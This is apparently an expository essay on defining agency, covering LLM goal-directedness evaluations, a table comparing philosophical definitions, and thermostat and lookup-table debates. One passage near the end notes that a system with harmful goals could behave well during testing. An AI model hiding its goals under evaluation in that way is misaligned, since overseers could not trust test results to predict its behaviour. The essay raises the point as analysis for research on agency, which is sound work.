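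Random behavior can be optimal for an agent with limited memory. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he takes each exit with probability *p*, he succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, which is highest at *p* = ½. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver with no memory, although a random policy scores 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

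### Tests on language models

Researchers have also begun to apply such measures to large language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how capable it is. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*₀ is the result of a random policy, and *R*\* is the result the model would get if it used its capabilities fully. To estimate *R*\*, they test the model separately on each part of the task.

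In one task, a model measures blocks that are between 5 and 10 centimeters high and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each measurement is off by about 10 percent, so repeating measurements helps. With four blocks, a random tower averages 15 centimeters. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 but averages 16.2, it gains 1.2 centimeters over random out of a possible 1.8, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

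The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

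A random policy scores 0 on this measure by definition. A rock builds nothing, which is the best it can do, so *R* equals *R*\* and it scores 1. Everitt and colleagues dropped models that failed to understand a task, which would exclude the rock in practice. The score is therefore informative only for systems that could have done better.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on grids of various sizes. They then rotated or mirrored the grids, or swapped the start with the goal, and found no statistically significant change in performance. Simple devices fail this relabeling test. A device that always goes right may reach a goal on the right, but it will miss it when the grid is mirrored.

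When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. An observer could explain this by a second goal of collecting keys or by a habit of going to keys, and the route alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Arghal and colleagues therefore also probed the model's internals and found that it encoded a rough map of its own position and the goal's. Its actions were broadly consistent with this map.

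### The verdicts side by side

The table compares the definitions of agency. Verdicts marked with a dagger (†) follow from the definition, but its source doesn't state them for that system. The other verdicts come from the sources.

| Definition | Stone | Thermostat | Lookup table | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: the intentional stance predicts it well | no† | yes | depends on its behavior† | no† |
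| Orseau and colleagues: a goal describes it better than a mechanism | no | borderline | depends on its behavior† | no (0.08) |
| Kenton and colleagues: it would adapt if its actions had other effects | no | only with its creation process | depends on its entries† | no† |
| MacDermott and colleagues: a goal predicts it better than chance | 0 for goals it can't influence† | top score for comfort† | depends on its entries and the goal† | 0 |
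| Abel and colleagues: it meets four conditions in a frame | depends on the frame | depends on the frame | depends on the frame† | depends on the frame† |
| McGregor and colleagues: it behaves as if it had a goal | yes† | yes | yes† | yes, but never as the only optimal policy† |
| Kagan and colleagues: its way of processing information changes with experience | no† | no | no† | no† |

The last row gives only a necessary condition for agency. Kagan and colleagues distinguish systems that only react, systems that have a memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose own activity changes their rules. In their view, only the third type can be an agent. They place simple thermostats in the first or second type, depending on the design, so simple thermostats don't qualify.

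The entry for random policies in the row for as-if agents assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't cover the forgetful driver.

### Whether a thermostat should count

Kagan and colleagues say that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, because it only reacts and can't evaluate alternatives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also places it below the minimum for an agent, because it keeps a set value but only compares the current temperature with it. These are reasons to think that the thermostat lacks something people have, but they don't show that a definition which includes it has no content.

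A definition of agency can include the thermostat and still exclude many other devices. In the heater example, if policies that make the room worse get negative scores, only one of the five policies has a positive score for comfort. The definition excludes a heater that is stuck on, stuck off, wired backwards or controlled by a coin toss. Watching a particular device on a cold day and a warm day could refute the claim that it pursues comfort. For this purpose, it is correct to include the thermostat.

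Calling a thermostat an agent becomes a mistake if people then expect it to have everything else they associate with agents. Its score on a measure of agency is not evidence that it would object to being switched off. Kagan and colleagues worry that calling such systems agents will lead people to hold them morally responsible, or to think that they deserve moral concern. A definition meant to settle those questions would need conditions that a thermostat fails, and an argument that those conditions matter morally.

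### Whether a lookup table should not

A definition of agency based only on behavior must treat an agent and a lookup table with the same policy alike, even if it also considers what they would do in situations that never arise. Many people think a definition must be wrong if a lookup table satisfies it, so they need one that refers to what happens inside the system. Only such a definition can include a chess player and exclude a table that copies her moves.

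That may be the right kind of definition, but a critic who uses the table as a counterexample has already assumed that agency lies in the mechanism, which defenders of behavioral definitions deny. They can reply that the table is an agent, though an impractically large one. The example shows that the two sides disagree, but it gives neither a reason to change its mind. The critic needs a separate argument for why the mechanism matters, just as someone would need an argument to show that running the same program requires more than having the same outputs.

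One such argument is that observers never see all of a system's behavior. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with harmful goals could behave well during testing. MacDermott and colleagues add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves take them to different parts of their environment. Knowing how a system works can help predict what it will do in untested situations. This is a good reason to examine the mechanism, but only as evidence about behavior, so someone who defines agency by behavior can accept the argument too.

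The dispute rarely affects the verdict on a real machine. A robot that makes one of ten observations at each of 50 steps can face 10⁵⁰ different sequences, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth, so nobody could build a table with an entry for every sequence. If a robot does well on a large random sample of those sequences, it must be doing something other than looking up stored answers.
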